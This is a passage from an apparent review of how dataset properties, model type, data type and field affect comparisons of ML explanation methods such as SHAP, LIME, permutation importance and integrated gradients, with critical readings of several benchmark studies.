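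Restricting the values changed the random forest's importance scores much less. This fits Selbæk and Hammer's suggestion that trees are less affected because their predictions stay within the range of values they learned. Predictions from a regression with interactions have no such limit. Switching to the random forest would therefore have reduced the problem here, but switching from SHAP to permutation importance would not have solved it.

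### Number of features

LIME estimates one coefficient per feature, so its sampling error grows with the number of features. In an ordinary linear regression on n altered copies, the random error in the fitted predictions is roughly proportional to the number of features divided by n. Doubling the number of features therefore requires about twice as many copies to keep the same precision.

Adding features also lowers the weight LIME gives a typical copy, because the copy is farther from the original. If LIME switches off each feature with probability one half, and squared distance is the number of features switched off, a typical copy is at a squared distance of 5 with 10 features and 20 with 40. With σ² = 5 in LIME's weighting formula, its weight falls from 0.37 to 0.02. Most copies then contribute little to the fit unless the user widens the neighbourhood, and widening it changes what LIME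 measures.

The number of possible subsets KernelSHAP samples from doubles with every added feature. In the binning experiment described below, Patel sampled 1,500 subsets for 12 features, more than a third of the 4,096 possible. With 24 features, 1,500 subsets would be less than 0.01% of the total. Low coverage adds noise only when features interact, because in a model that adds up separate effects, the results for a few subsets determine the results for all the others. TreeSHAP avoids this noise because it does not sample subsets. KernelSHAP also queries the model several times per subset, since it averages over different replacement values. Patel used 40 replacement values per subset, for up to 60,000 queries per explanation, compared with 5,000 for LIME.

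The mathematics is sound, but there is little direct evidence about rankings. Pereira and colleagues' results with 200 samples fit this account, but their datasets differed in many ways besides the number of features.

### Noise and class imbalance

*Feature Importance Depends on Properties of the Data* (Ayad, Bonnier and colleagues, 2025) studied noise using 24 simulated datasets with two features each. The label depended on both features together in half of the datasets and only on x₁ in the other half. The correlation between the features ranged from 0 to 1, and the researchers flipped none, a quarter or half of the labels.

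One study explained decision trees with LIME, KernelSHAP, Shapley value sampling, TreeSHAP, Tree Interpreter and local surrogates. Tree Interpreter follows an input down the tree and credits each feature with the changes in the average prediction at its splits. Local surrogates, like LIME, fit a simple model near the input. Noise affected Tree Interpreter most and LIME and local surrogates least, but those two were still inaccurate because they gave too much importance to irrelevant features.

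Noise can change an explanation by changing the model. Flipping half the labels makes them random, and one tree trained on such labels split only on x₂, although the original rule used only x₁. A correct explanation of that tree would give all the credit to x₂. An explainer that still credited x₁ would look robust to noise but be wrong about the model.

The three SHAP methods gave similar explanations, which were the furthest from those Ayad and colleagues considered correct. This is weak evidence against SHAP, because some of the explanations they considered correct do not describe the models. When only x₁ determined the label, Ayad and colleagues set the correct importance of x₂ equal to its correlation with x₁. But without label noise, every decision tree on these datasets used only x₁. Marginal SHAP would correctly give x₂ zero importance for these trees, which would count as an error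 if x₁ and x₂ were correlated.

Ayad and colleagues also explained random forests on four real datasets. On German Credit, they measured consistency (the average distance between a method's attributions and those of the other methods) and stability (here, the distance between explanations of neighbouring inputs). Lower values are better for both.

| Method | Consistency | Stability |
|---|---|---|
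| KernelSHAP, TreeSHAP, Shapley value sampling | 0.45 each | 0.03 each |
| Tree Interpreter | 0.54 | 0.02 |
| Local surrogates | 0.74 | 0.03 |
| LIME | 1.18 | 0.00 |

SHAP was the most consistent method and LIME the most stable. Consistency measures how closely a method agrees with other methods on the same input, while stability measures how little its own explanations change between similar inputs. For example, if SHAP gives a feature 0.30 for one applicant and 0.33 for a similar one, while LIME gives it 1.20 for both, LIME is perfectly stable but disagrees with SHAP. Neither score measures how well a method describes the forest.

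The consistency score also favours SHAP because three of the six methods estimate Shapley values, while LIME has no near-duplicates to lower its average distance. If the three SHAP methods gave identical results, one with an average distance of 0.45 from the other five methods would have an average distance of 0.75 from the three that are not SHAP.

LIME's lead in stability did not carry over to the other datasets:

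| Dataset | Rows | Features | SHAP methods | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 1,000 | 23 | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Heart disease | 303 | 13 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Adult census income | 32,561 | 11 | 0.00 to 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Cervical cancer | 858 | 35 | 0.34 | 0.46 |

The order therefore changed between datasets even though the metric stayed the same, but the datasets differ in size, features and noise, so the reversal cannot be traced to one property. The consistency scores are harder to compare because at least some of them must be wrong or on different scales. On the Adult data, LIME's average distance from the other methods was 0.15, so those methods should be within about 0.30 of one another on average, but their own reported average distances range from 0.43 to 0.70. The cervical cancer scores have the same problem.

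None of these results isolates the effect of class imbalance. Ayad and colleagues list the Adult data as balanced, although Patel reports that only 24% of the people in it earned more than $50,000. Imbalance could matter for permutation importance when it is measured by the drop in accuracy. Suppose a single yes-or-no feature identifies every positive case among 1,000. If there are 500 positives, shuffling the feature lowers accuracy from 100% to about 50%. If there are 10, accuracy falls only to about 98%, because shuffling produces about 10 missed cases and 10 false alarms. Imbalance shrinks every feature's score this way, so the ranking could stay the same, but random variation could more easily hide the differences between features.

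### Feature encoding

Patel's binning experiment tested how encoding affects SHAP and LIME by grouping ages without retraining the random forest. Each of the six versions used 3, 5 or 10 bins, either of equal width or with equal numbers of people, and replaced each age with the midpoint of its bin. With three bins, this changed ages by an average of 6.4 years.

The change in KernelSHAP's attribution to age was 2.4 to 59 times its variation between repeated runs. LIME's change exceeded its own noise only in the two versions with three bins. As a share of the total attribution, SHAP's change was 3 to 14 times LIME's. The forest's predictions hardly changed, with at most 5.8% of people moving to the other class. The order of the features was also steady, with a median rank correlation of at least 0.979, so a reader interested only in the top three features would usually have seen no change.

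Patel gives three possible explanations for the difference between SHAP and LIME:

- **Definition.** SHAP values must add up to the gap between the prediction and the average, so any change in that gap has to appear in the attributions. LIME's intercept can absorb such a change. Changes in SHAP's age attribution had a correlation of 0.42 to 0.76 with changes in the prediction, compared with about 0.1 for LIME.
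- **Structure.** Binning turns the effect of age into a staircase. LIME still samples unbinned ages and fits a straight line, which can smooth out the steps. For KernelSHAP, Patel proves that binning is equivalent to explaining the original forest with binned ages in both the input and the reference data.
- **Noise.** LIME's variation between runs may hide an effect as large as SHAP's.

Noise seems the least convincing of the three explanations. Patel used the same random draws before and after binning, so much of the sampling noise should have cancelled. With ten bins, LIME's median change was only 0.0001 to 0.0002, compared with 0.0023 between runs with different draws. The other two explanations could both be true. Patel proposes narrowing LIME's neighbourhood until it is smaller than a bin, which should make LIME respond more if the straight line was smoothing out the steps.

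SHAP's larger response may be justified, because the forest received different ages. SHAP was less stable than LIME when the encoding changed, but more stable between runs. The evidence covers one feature, one dataset and one forest.

### Interactions and cancelling effects

*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tested explainers on small neural networks built by hand, so the calculation inside each network was known. One network computes a weighted sum. In another, each yes-or-no feature changes the weight of a continuous feature. In a third, yes-or-no features can cancel the effect of continuous ones. The table shows the mean squared error between each explanation and the known answer, averaged over five versions of each network.

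| Method | Weighted sum | Interactions | Cancelling effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.000 | 0.073 | 0.055 |
| LIME with the lasso | 0.005 | 0.090 | 0.092 |
| LIME without a penalty | 0.000 | 0.099 | 0.179 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.128 | 0.470 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.175 |

The methods score almost equally on the weighted sum, but their scores differ more when features interact or cancel. The first four methods kept the same order on both harder tasks when Lee and colleagues trained ordinary networks on the same data. The gap between KernelSHAP and Shapley value sampling probably reflects estimation error, as in Sithakoul and colleagues' benchmark. The cancelling task has 20 features, which form about a million subsets.

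However, the built-in answers favor one way of dividing credit between features. Suppose a continuous feature x has a weight of 1 when c = 0 and 3 when c = 1. At x = 1 and c = 1, the output is 3. Lee and colleagues first set x to zero, which lowers the output from 3 to 0, and then c, which changes nothing, so their correct answer is 3 for x and 0 for c. Shapley values average over both orders and give 2 for x and 1 for c, so even an exact Shapley calculation would lose points.

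Removing c first would lower the output from 3 to 1, and removing x would then lower it to 0. The correct answer would become 1 for x and 2 for c, and integrated gradients would lose its perfect score. Lee and colleagues use this alternative order for cancelling effects. Their tests are therefore strong evidence that the methods differ in how they handle interactions, but only weak evidence about which method handles them best.

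### Dataset difficulty

Ribeiro, Silva and colleagues (2021) made an early attempt to connect explanations with general dataset difficulty in *Does Dataset Complexity Matters for Model Explainers?* (this Ribeiro is not LIME's first author). They grouped 41 classification datasets by 15 properties, including the numbers of rows and features and the class balance. They then trained a random forest and a boosted-tree model on each dataset and compared global importance rankings from six tools, including SHAP. They could not include LIME because of software problems.

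Ribeiro and colleagues report that the rankings had little correlation on the datasets they considered complex. On the simpler ones, the correlations ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. They conclude that complexity reduces agreement. However, they describe the complex datasets as having more features, yet that group includes a banknote dataset with four features, and the simple group includes a spam dataset with 57.

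Differences in the number of features could produce the same pattern by chance. The standard deviation of the rank correlation between two random rankings is 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.58 for four features and 0.13 for 57. Datasets with few features would therefore show more strong correlations, both positive and negative, even if the tools' rankings were unrelated. The study is useful mainly because it raised the question early.

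### Model family

Models can make the same prediction but rely on different features. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana B, 2026) compared the SHAP rankings of four types of tree model and a logistic regression on 24 datasets, using only inputs that all five assigned to the same class. The average rank correlation was 0.676 between two tree models and 0.415 between a tree model and logistic regression. On the Adult data, one boosted-tree model's top features were marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression's were education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination could reach different conclusions from the two explanations.

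Thackshanaramana B attributes the gap to interactions, which trees can represent and a linear model cannot. But the paper's claim that the gap disappears when the true process has no interactions is too strong, because curved effects can also produce a gap. Suppose the outcome is x₁² + x₂, with independent features and x₁ distributed symmetrically around zero. The best linear model gives x₁ a weight of zero, while a tree model can learn its curved effect, so their explanations differ.

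Part of the measured gap may also come from the explainers. Thackshanaramana B used TreeSHAP for the trees but KernelSHAP with 1,000 samples for logistic regression, on datasets with up to 856 features. Sampling error would lower the correlation only for pairs that include logistic regression, and would lower it more when there are many features. This could partly explain the low agreement of 0.287 between trees and logistic regression on datasets with more than 50 features. When Thackshanaramana B used LIME for all the models on five datasets, the gap was 0.078 instead of 0.261, although LIME's linear fits may have hidden some real differences.

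A controlled experiment compared explanations from models trained on the same data. The correlation was 0.369 between a boosted-tree model and logistic regression, and 1.000 between two copies of the boosted-tree model with different random seeds. The second figure may be uninformative, because with default settings this software uses no randomness in training, so the two copies would be identical. In another comparison, pairs of neural networks had a correlation of 0.552, barely above the 0.509 between networks and trees. For networks, retraining may therefore change an explanation nearly as much as changing the model family.

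In *Explanation Stability Is a Property of the Model–Method Pair, Not the Model*, Elangovan and Ting (2026) argue that researchers should not call a model's explanations stable without naming the explanation method. They trained three image networks to classify chest X-rays and produced heat maps with two gradient-based methods, LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++. They measured how much the areas highlighted before the last stage of training overlapped with those highlighted after it, where a score of 1 means identical areas. The comparison used 2,430 images that all three networks classified correctly both times.

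| Network | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| InceptionV3 | 0.777 | 0.643 |
| DenseNet201 | 0.699 | 0.690 |
| ResNet50V2 | 0.519 | 0.383 |

The most stable network is InceptionV3 under LayerCAM and DenseNet201 under Grad-CAM++, which supports Elangovan and Ting's argument. But LayerCAM scores higher than Grad-CAM++ for all three networks, so the ranking of the methods does not change. The networks changed during training, so a faithful explanation might have needed to change too. The experiment did not include SHAP or LIME.

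### Strength of the evidence by property

| Property | Mechanism | Methods affected | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | Shuffling creates inputs where flexible models extrapolate | Permutation importance | Strong: theory and controlled simulations |
| Correlation | Models divide shared effects differently, and filling creates unrealistic inputs | SHAP with marginal filling | Strong for the mechanism; extreme values shown for one regression |
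| Number of features | More coefficients and subsets to estimate | LIME, KernelSHAP | Strong mathematically; little direct testing |
| Label noise | The model learns false patterns | All, through the model; Tree Interpreter most in one study | Weak: two-feature simulations with disputable answers |
| Class imbalance | Rare cases have little effect on accuracy | Permutation importance | Mechanism only |
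| Encoding | Binning changes the inputs to the model | KernelSHAP more than LIME | Good, but for one feature, dataset and forest |
| Interactions and cancelling effects | Methods divide joint effects differently | SHAP, LIME, gradient methods | Strong that scores separate; weak on which method is best |
| General difficulty | Unclear | Global importance rankings | Very weak: the groups conflict with their description |
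| Model family | Models reach similar predictions in different ways | SHAP, and LIME to a lesser extent | Moderate for different explanations; weak for a change in the best method |

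## Do fields and data types have different winners?

Correlation between features, their number and the type of model can all change how explanation methods compare, and all three vary within a field as well as between fields. A field could still have its own best method if its datasets tended to share these properties. Researchers in medicine, weather forecasting and climate science have compared methods on their own data, and others have compared methods across tables, images and text.

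### Heart disease and thyroid cancer

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and colleagues (2026), in *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening*, tested whether KernelSHAP and LIME could recover a model's importance ranking when treating it as a black box. They had a known answer to score the explanations against because they used an explainable boosting machine, which people can read directly. It adds up a learned curve for each feature and a learned surface for some pairs of features. They used survey answers from 442,067 US adults to predict who had ever had a heart attack. They also ran TreeSHAP, but on a separate boosted-tree model.

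| Explainer | Model explained | Kendall's τ with the known ranking |
|---|---|---|
| TreeSHAP | Separate boosted trees | 0.884 |
| KernelSHAP, 25 samples | The readable model | 0.724 |
| KernelSHAP, 500 samples | The readable model | 0.870 |
| LIME | The readable model | Levelled off at about 0.63 |

A τ of 0.870 means KernelSHAP put about 93% of feature pairs in the right order, compared with 81% for LIME. Bin Tareaf and colleagues report a Jaccard index of 0.45 for LIME's ten most important features, which corresponds to about six correct features and four misidentified ones, slightly fewer than the "roughly half" they describe.

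The "samples" are probably people whose explanations the researchers averaged, since TreeSHAP does not sample feature subsets but still had a sample size of up to 10,000. If so, KernelSHAP's improvement mainly shows that 25 people are too few to represent a population. More samples did not help LIME, which suggests that it was measuring something different. The reference model adds up a separate curve for each feature, and the usual importance score for such a model is the average absolute height of each curve. Those heights are also the marginal SHAP values, so the reference ranking uses nearly the same definition of importance as SHAP. LIME would score lower here even with no sampling noise. The TreeSHAP figure is harder to interpret, because even a perfect explanation of the boosted trees could differ from the ranking of another model.

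*ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) found that LIME did better than SHAP on two other medical datasets. The study explained 100 predictions of heart disease, made by a neural network from 13 features, and 100 predictions of whether thyroid cancer would return, made by a random forest from 16 features. It also tested Anchor, which explains a prediction with an if-then rule that is enough to produce it. Lower scores are better on all three metrics below. The Lipschitz score measures how much an explanation changes relative to a small change in the input, and effective complexity counts the features that matter in the explanation.

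| Metric | Dataset | LIME | SHAP | Anchor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infidelity | Heart | 0.30 | 0.36 | – |
| Infidelity | Thyroid | 0.08 | 0.23 | – |
| Lipschitz | Heart | 0.16 | 1.76 | 0.88 |
| Lipschitz | Thyroid | 1.65 | 1.97 | 1.49 |
| Effective complexity | Heart | 4.16 | 8.57 | 3.48 |
| Effective complexity | Thyroid | 5.22 | 7.56 | 4.51 |

LIME beat SHAP in every row, but not always by a clear margin. The standard deviations for infidelity on the heart data were about 0.4, so with 100 predictions the gap of 0.06 is about one standard error. The gap on the thyroid data is about 15 standard errors. LIME's large lead in stability on the heart data almost disappeared on the thyroid data, where Anchor narrowly had the best score. Corrales and colleagues say that SHAP's instability and complexity both increase as the number of features grows from 13 to 16. But SHAP's complexity fell, and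 the model changed along with the dataset.

They also had a language model play three kinds of user and rate the explanations from 1 to 5. SHAP scored highest on both datasets, averaging 3.9 and 4.1, compared with 3.7 and 3.9 for LIME. These ratings are weak evidence of how real patients or doctors would judge the explanations.

The two heart studies favour different methods, but they also used different metrics. Bin Tareaf and colleagues scored agreement with known importances, while Corrales and colleagues scored infidelity and stability. Results can differ even when two studies both report stability. Ayad and colleagues found SHAP more stable than LIME for a random forest on a heart disease dataset with 13 features, probably the same dataset that Corrales and colleagues used. Corrales and colleagues used a neural network and a different formula for stability, and found LIME about 11 times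 as stable as SHAP.

### Severe storms and icy roads

The weather comparisons include permutation importance. In *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 1*, Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2022) explained four forecasting models. Three logistic regressions predicted whether a storm would bring a tornado, severe hail or severe wind, using 113 features of the storm and its surroundings. A random forest used 30 features to predict whether a road surface would be below freezing.

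On average, two methods shared six of their top ten features but gave the same rank to only two or three of them. Both figures are well above chance, since two random rankings of 30 features would share about three of their top ten and match in about 0.3 positions. Feature-effect curves from different methods agreed closely wherever there was plenty of data.

Flora, Potvin and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 2*, tested which feature rankings were most faithful, meaning how closely each feature's assigned importance matched its contribution to the model's performance. With all the features included, permutation importance was generally less faithful than SHAP, LIME, the logistic regression coefficients and a ranking based on how much each ALE curve varied.

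They next removed redundant features, first by hand and then with a regression that sets the coefficients of unhelpful features to zero. This left 11 of the 30 road features and at most about 30 of the 113 storm features. The new models performed about as well as the old ones, but ordinary permutation importance was now the most faithful method.

This reversal happened within one field, with the same forecasting tasks and the same definition of faithfulness. It fits Hooker and Mentch's finding that correlation distorts permutation importance. Flora and colleagues also reduced the number of features and retrained the models, so correlation may not explain all of it. Their definition of faithfulness favours permutation importance, which measures performance directly, but it did so both before and after they removed features, so it cannot explain the reversal.

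Flora and colleagues also report that removing features cut the spread in a feature's rank between methods by a factor of 2 to 10. Part of that reduction comes from having fewer possible ranks. If the rankings were random, the spread would be proportional to the number of features, so going from 113 features to the 13 they kept for tornadoes would cut it almost ninefold without any improvement in agreement.

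A later guide for the same field, *A Machine Learning Explainability Tutorial for Atmospheric Sciences*, concentrates on Shapley-based techniques. That may be sensible for forecasters who want to explain individual predictions, but these techniques did not rank first in the reduced weather models.

### Temperature maps

Climate researchers often work with maps instead of tables. In *Finding the right XAI method*, Bommer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023) trained two neural networks to identify which decade a temperature map came from. The maps came from 40 runs of a climate model, each with one map per year from 1920 to 2080, and each map had 13,680 grid points. One network treated the map as a plain list of numbers. The other was a convolutional network, which takes account of where the points lie.

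They compared several gradient-based methods with DeepSHAP, a fast approximation of SHAP for neural networks, and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes a prediction back through the network and divides it among the inputs. They did not test LIME, permutation importance or partial dependence. The scores measured improvement over a random explanation on five properties: faithfulness, stability under small input changes, complexity, localisation (whether the explanation highlights the expected region) and randomisation (whether the explanation changes when the network's weights or the class being explained are randomised).

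On both networks, integrated gradients, LRP and gradient times input did well on faithfulness, stability and complexity but poorly on randomisation. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and two related methods that add noise to the network's weights were about as stable, but did better on randomisation and worse on faithfulness and complexity.

The first group measures contributions and the second measures slopes. The winners in Han and colleagues' tests on life expectancy and home credit split the same way, so the division is not specific to climate science. For some methods, stability, complexity and localisation also differed between the two networks, even though the data were identical.

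Flora and colleagues and Bommer and colleagues both studied the atmosphere, but the two groups compared largely different methods. Flora and colleagues reduced each storm to a table row of quantities such as its average updraft, while Bommer and colleagues kept the whole map. In this field, how researchers prepare the data affects which explanation methods they can reasonably use.

### Photographs, scans and point clouds

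Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, separated the effects of dataset, model and data type better than any of the field studies. Their benchmark, LATEC, evaluates 17 explanation methods with 20 metrics on three data types: images, volumes (three-dimensional scans) and point clouds (sets of points on an object's surface). Each data type has three datasets and three models. Two of the models are convolutional networks and the third is a transformer, a network that learns which parts of an input to relate to each other.

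The table shows average faithfulness ranks for five methods, where 1 is best. Expected gradients approximates SHAP by averaging integrated gradients over many reference inputs. DeepLift SHAP does something similar with DeepLift.

| Method | Convolutional: images | Volumes | Point clouds | Transformer: images | Volumes | Point clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gradients | 1 | 5.5 | 11 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
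| DeepLift SHAP | 2 | 4 | 9 | 3 | 6.5 | 8.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 6 | 1 | 5 | 6.5 | 2 | 6 |
| KernelSHAP | 13 | 9.5 | 7 | 15 | 14 | 4.5 |
| LIME | 14 | 9.5 | 2.5 | 16.5 | 15 | 2 |
| *Number of methods* | *14* | *14* | *11* | *17* | *17* | *14* |

The ranking of methods changes a great deal between data types. With convolutional networks, LIME came last on images and close to the top on point clouds, while expected gradients came first on images and last on point clouds. Klein and colleagues recommend expected gradients as a first choice in various situations because it consistently ranks high, but the point cloud results don't support that advice. SHAP's rank also depends on how the Shapley values are approximated. On images, three approximations ranked 1st, 2nd and 13th out of 14.

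LIME and KernelSHAP used only ten samples per explanation, so their image results are weak evidence about either method. The researchers divided each image into patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which gives 196 patches for an image of 224 by 224 pixels. Ten predictions are too few to determine a coefficient for each patch.

Too few samples cannot explain why the two methods did better on point clouds, though. Klein and colleagues point to the lower dimension of that data, but they treated each of 1,024 points as a separate feature and again used ten samples. The choice of regression may have contributed, since they fitted the linear models with the lasso for images and volumes and with ridge regression for point clouds. With ten samples, the lasso can give weight to at most ten patches, while ridge regression can give weight to every point. They kept the same settings for integrated gradients throughout,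 and its rank changed less than LIME's.

Klein and colleagues found only minor differences in rank between datasets of the same type. The three image datasets contain everyday photographs, retina scans and satellite pictures, while all three volume datasets are medical. So the ranks stayed much the same when the field changed from photography to medicine, but changed when the data type went from medical images to medical volumes. Because there is only one image dataset per field, other differences between the datasets could be hiding a strong effect of field, but they would have to offset most of it. This comparison is the best evidence here that data type matters more than field.

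Ranks also changed little between models, except for those of LRP and a family of methods, including Grad-CAM++, that use a network's internal activations. The metric mattered much more. On images, occlusion ranked 2nd out of 17 on faithfulness correlation and 16th on pixel flipping, which alters pixels in order of their attribution. Klein and colleagues explain that occlusion gives credit to whole regions, so it does better on metrics that alter regions than on metrics that alter single pixels. Occlusion's ranks were significantly more consistent across metrics than random ranks in only about 27% of cases. A researcher who used one metric on photographs and another on retina scans could easily have mistaken the effect of the metric for a difference between fields.

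### Film reviews

In *Explainable AI for Text Classification*, Cesarini, Malandri and colleagues (2024) trained a linear classifier to separate positive from negative film reviews. Its input recorded only which words a review contained, not their order. They varied the number of words it could use and measured faithfulness correlation on 50 reviews. They also tested quantitative input influence (QII), which breaks the correlations between inputs before measuring the effect of each one.

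| Number of words | LIME | SHAP | QII | Random explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.94 | −0.10 | −0.03 | 0.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.95 | 0.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.92 | Needed over 64 GB of memory | Took too long | 0.02 |

LIME took about one second per explanation at every vocabulary size, while SHAP took 0.2 seconds with 100 words and 40 seconds with 1,000. With a large vocabulary, someone might choose LIME for its speed before comparing how faithful the two methods are. However, a linear model doesn't need a slow version of SHAP, because its marginal SHAP values follow directly from the coefficients and the feature averages.

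SHAP may have scored badly with 100 words because it gives credit for words that are absent. Suppose "awful" lowers the model's output by 2 and appears in 20% of reviews. A review without it receives −2 × (0 − 0.2) = +0.4 for its absence, but a test that removes words by setting them to zero shows no effect because the word is already missing. SHAP can therefore score badly even when it is exactly right about the model. With only ten words, the metric was too noisy to use, since a random explanation scored −0.82.

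LIME's good result agrees with earlier evidence from book and DVD reviews, where Ribeiro and colleagues found that it recovered more than 90% of the important words for models that used at most ten words per prediction. Both studies used models simple enough that the correct explanation was fairly clear, so neither shows that LIME is better for a large language model, where the meaning of a word depends on the words around it.

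Cesarini and colleagues also asked 42 people to judge explanations from LIME, Anchor, a global logistic regression and a global decision tree, but not SHAP. Of 39 valid answers about which explanation was the most trustworthy, 27 were for logistic regression and only two were for LIME. LIME also had the lowest satisfaction score, 2.55 out of 5, compared with 3.04 for logistic regression.

The participants' comments suggest that they trusted words that sounded relevant to films. A global explanation lists words that matter across all reviews, so it tends to sound sensible even if few of those words affected the review in question. People can therefore have little trust in LIME's explanations on the same dataset where those explanations are highly faithful.

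### One metric for tables, images and text

Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?*, used one metric on all three data types. It measures what they call explanatory inversion, in which an explanation follows the model's output instead of showing how the inputs produced it. Their score combines two quantities:

inversion = √{ [ R² + (1 − F)² ] / 2 }.

R is the correlation between changes in the attributions and changes in the output. F, their measure of faithfulness, is the average change in the output when each feature is altered, weighted by the attributions. Lower inversion is better.

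The datasets were synthetic. The tabular data had six features, two of which determined the outcome. Each image showed a circle or a square, and the model had to tell them apart. Sentences belonged to the positive class if they contained "apple" or "banana". In a second test, Tan and colleagues added a misleading clue that had played no part in training, such as a bright pixel in the corner of every square's image or the word "peach" in most positive sentences. The results table gives the scores as percentages.

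| Data and model | SHAP | LIME | SHAP's rise with the clue | LIME's rise with the clue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table, random forest | 24.0 | **21.8** | **14.2** | 17.5 |
| Table, support vector machine | **23.8** | 24.0 | **15.1** | 16.5 |
| Table, neural network | **25.7** | 26.8 | **16.6** | 16.7 |
| Images, convolutional network | **46.4** | 53.8 | 16.5 | **8.3** |
| Text, small transformer | 60.9 | **58.0** | 10.0 | **0.4** |

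In the first two columns, the better method changes between models on the same tabular dataset, so the winner can change without a new data type. Those gaps are also small, and Tan and colleagues averaged over only three seeds. The last two columns look more like an effect of data type, since the clue affected SHAP less on tabular data and LIME less on images and text. But one of the tabular gaps is only 0.1, and images and text have one dataset and one model each. On images, LIME's smaller rise also reflects its worse starting point, because both methods ended at about 62.

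Scores can't be compared across data types. F is a weighted average of output changes, so it can't exceed the largest change from altering one feature. If a sentence contains both "apple" and "banana", a correct model gives the same answer if you remove either one. F is then close to zero for any explanation, and inversion can't be much below 71%. The high scores for text may therefore come from the sentences rather than from SHAP or LIME.

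R also points out that SHAP's attributions change whenever the model's output does, because of the method's summing property. Counting that change as a fault therefore penalises SHAP for one of its defining properties.

### Why partial dependence is rare for pixels and words

None of the image or text comparisons above includes partial dependence. The method works best when a feature means the same thing in every row, as age or blood pressure does. A pixel's meaning varies from image to image because the object can be anywhere in the frame.

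Partial dependence can hide a pixel's effect completely because it averages over the other pixels. Suppose a model detects edges by returning 1 when two neighbouring pixels differ and 0 when they match, and each pixel is black or white with equal probability. Changing either pixel always changes the output. But the average prediction is 0.5 whether the first pixel is black or white, so its partial dependence curve is flat. Neighbouring pixels in real images usually match, so the method would also query the model on many unrealistic images, as it does with correlated columns in a table.

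The curves also take a lot of computation. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 50,176 positions, so computing a curve for each position at 25 values over 1,000 images would take about 1.25 billion queries and produce more curves than anyone could read.

Partial dependence reduces to one number per word if the model records only which words are present, because each curve then has two points. If the model reads words in order, a curve for "the third word" is hard to interpret because the third word means something different in every sentence. Permutation importance has a similar problem, since shuffling one pixel or one word position rarely affects accuracy much.

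Cesarini and colleagues note that explanations of images usually work with features larger than single pixels. Partial dependence becomes useful again if researchers first turn the images into a table of measurements with stable meanings, such as the size of a tumour or the average updraft in a storm.

### How often winners differ by chance

Someone who compares a medical study with a credit study may find that SHAP won in one and LIME in the other. Suppose that the field has no effect at all, and that method A beats method B on 60% of datasets in every field. With one dataset from each of two fields, there are four possible results:

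| Winner in medicine | Winner in credit | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| A | B | 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 |
| B | A | 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24 |
| B | B | 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16 |

The two fields have different winners 48% of the time (0.24 + 0.24). With one dataset from each of five fields, there is a 91% chance that the fields don't all have the same winner. Comparing more methods would make this even more likely.

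It is hard to tell a strong field effect from none with only one dataset from each field. If A won on 80% of medical datasets but only 20% of credit datasets, one dataset from each would show different winners 68% of the time, compared with 48% if the field had no effect.

Comparisons between fields also involve different datasets, models and settings. Kim's three datasets came from different fields, but they also differed greatly in size. Wang and colleagues' simulated datasets belonged to no field, yet the quality of SHAP and LIME still varied widely among them. Software defaults can add further differences. *Trusting the Explainers* (2022) attributes LIME's sparse explanations of online courses to a default limit of ten features. If a medical researcher had raised that limit, the change in setting alone would have made LIME look more selective in education than in medicine.

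### Separating the field from everything else

A study that isolated the effect of the field would need several datasets from each field, and would have to use the same explainers, models, metrics, replacement values and sampling budgets on all of them. It would repeat each test with new random seeds to measure noise. For each dataset, it could then take the difference between two methods' scores and split it into parts:

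difference = overall average + field effect + dataset effect + noise.

The field matters if the gap between two methods varies more between fields than we would expect from its variation among datasets within a field. For example, suppose SHAP's lead over LIME is 0.10, −0.04 and 0.06 on three medical datasets, and 0.08, −0.05 and 0.03 on three credit datasets. The averages, 0.04 and 0.02, differ by only 0.02, but the leads within each field span more than 0.12, so there is no sign of a field effect. A researcher who tested only the first medical dataset and the second credit dataset would have reported that SHAP wins in medicine and LIME wins in credit.

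Three datasets per field would be enough to illustrate the idea but too few to detect most real effects. If SHAP won on 80% of datasets in one field and 40% in another, a study counting wins would, by a standard calculation, need about 23 datasets per field to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Measuring how far ahead the winner was on each dataset, instead of only counting wins, could reduce that number.

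The researchers would also need the datasets from each field to be similar in size, number of features and feature correlation, or varied enough to adjust for these properties. If permutation importance did worse in medicine only because medical datasets had more correlated features, the field would help predict which method does best without being the cause. Someone with a dataset would learn more from measuring its feature correlation than from knowing its field.

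None of the comparisons above used this design to test fields. LATEC comes closest, with three datasets and three models for each data type, but it has only one image dataset for each field, and some of its settings differ between data types. Flora and colleagues used four datasets from a single field. Sithakoul and colleagues used about 50 tabular datasets with the same models and metrics, but did not group them by field. Someone could label those datasets by field and compare the groups without designing a new benchmark, if enough fields had more than one or two datasets.

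## Which method helps people do a real task, and how should one choose?

The benchmarks described so far score explanations against a model or a known formula. But a fraud analyst or a doctor wants to make good decisions, and even a perfectly faithful explanation may not help with that, because it shows why the model made a prediction but not whether the prediction is correct.

Suppose a model is right in 80 of 100 cases. Someone who always follows it is also right in 80. Explanations can improve on this only by helping the person spot the model's mistakes. If the explanations lead them to overrule the model ten times, and the model was wrong in four of those cases, they correct four mistakes and make six new ones, which leaves them right in 78.

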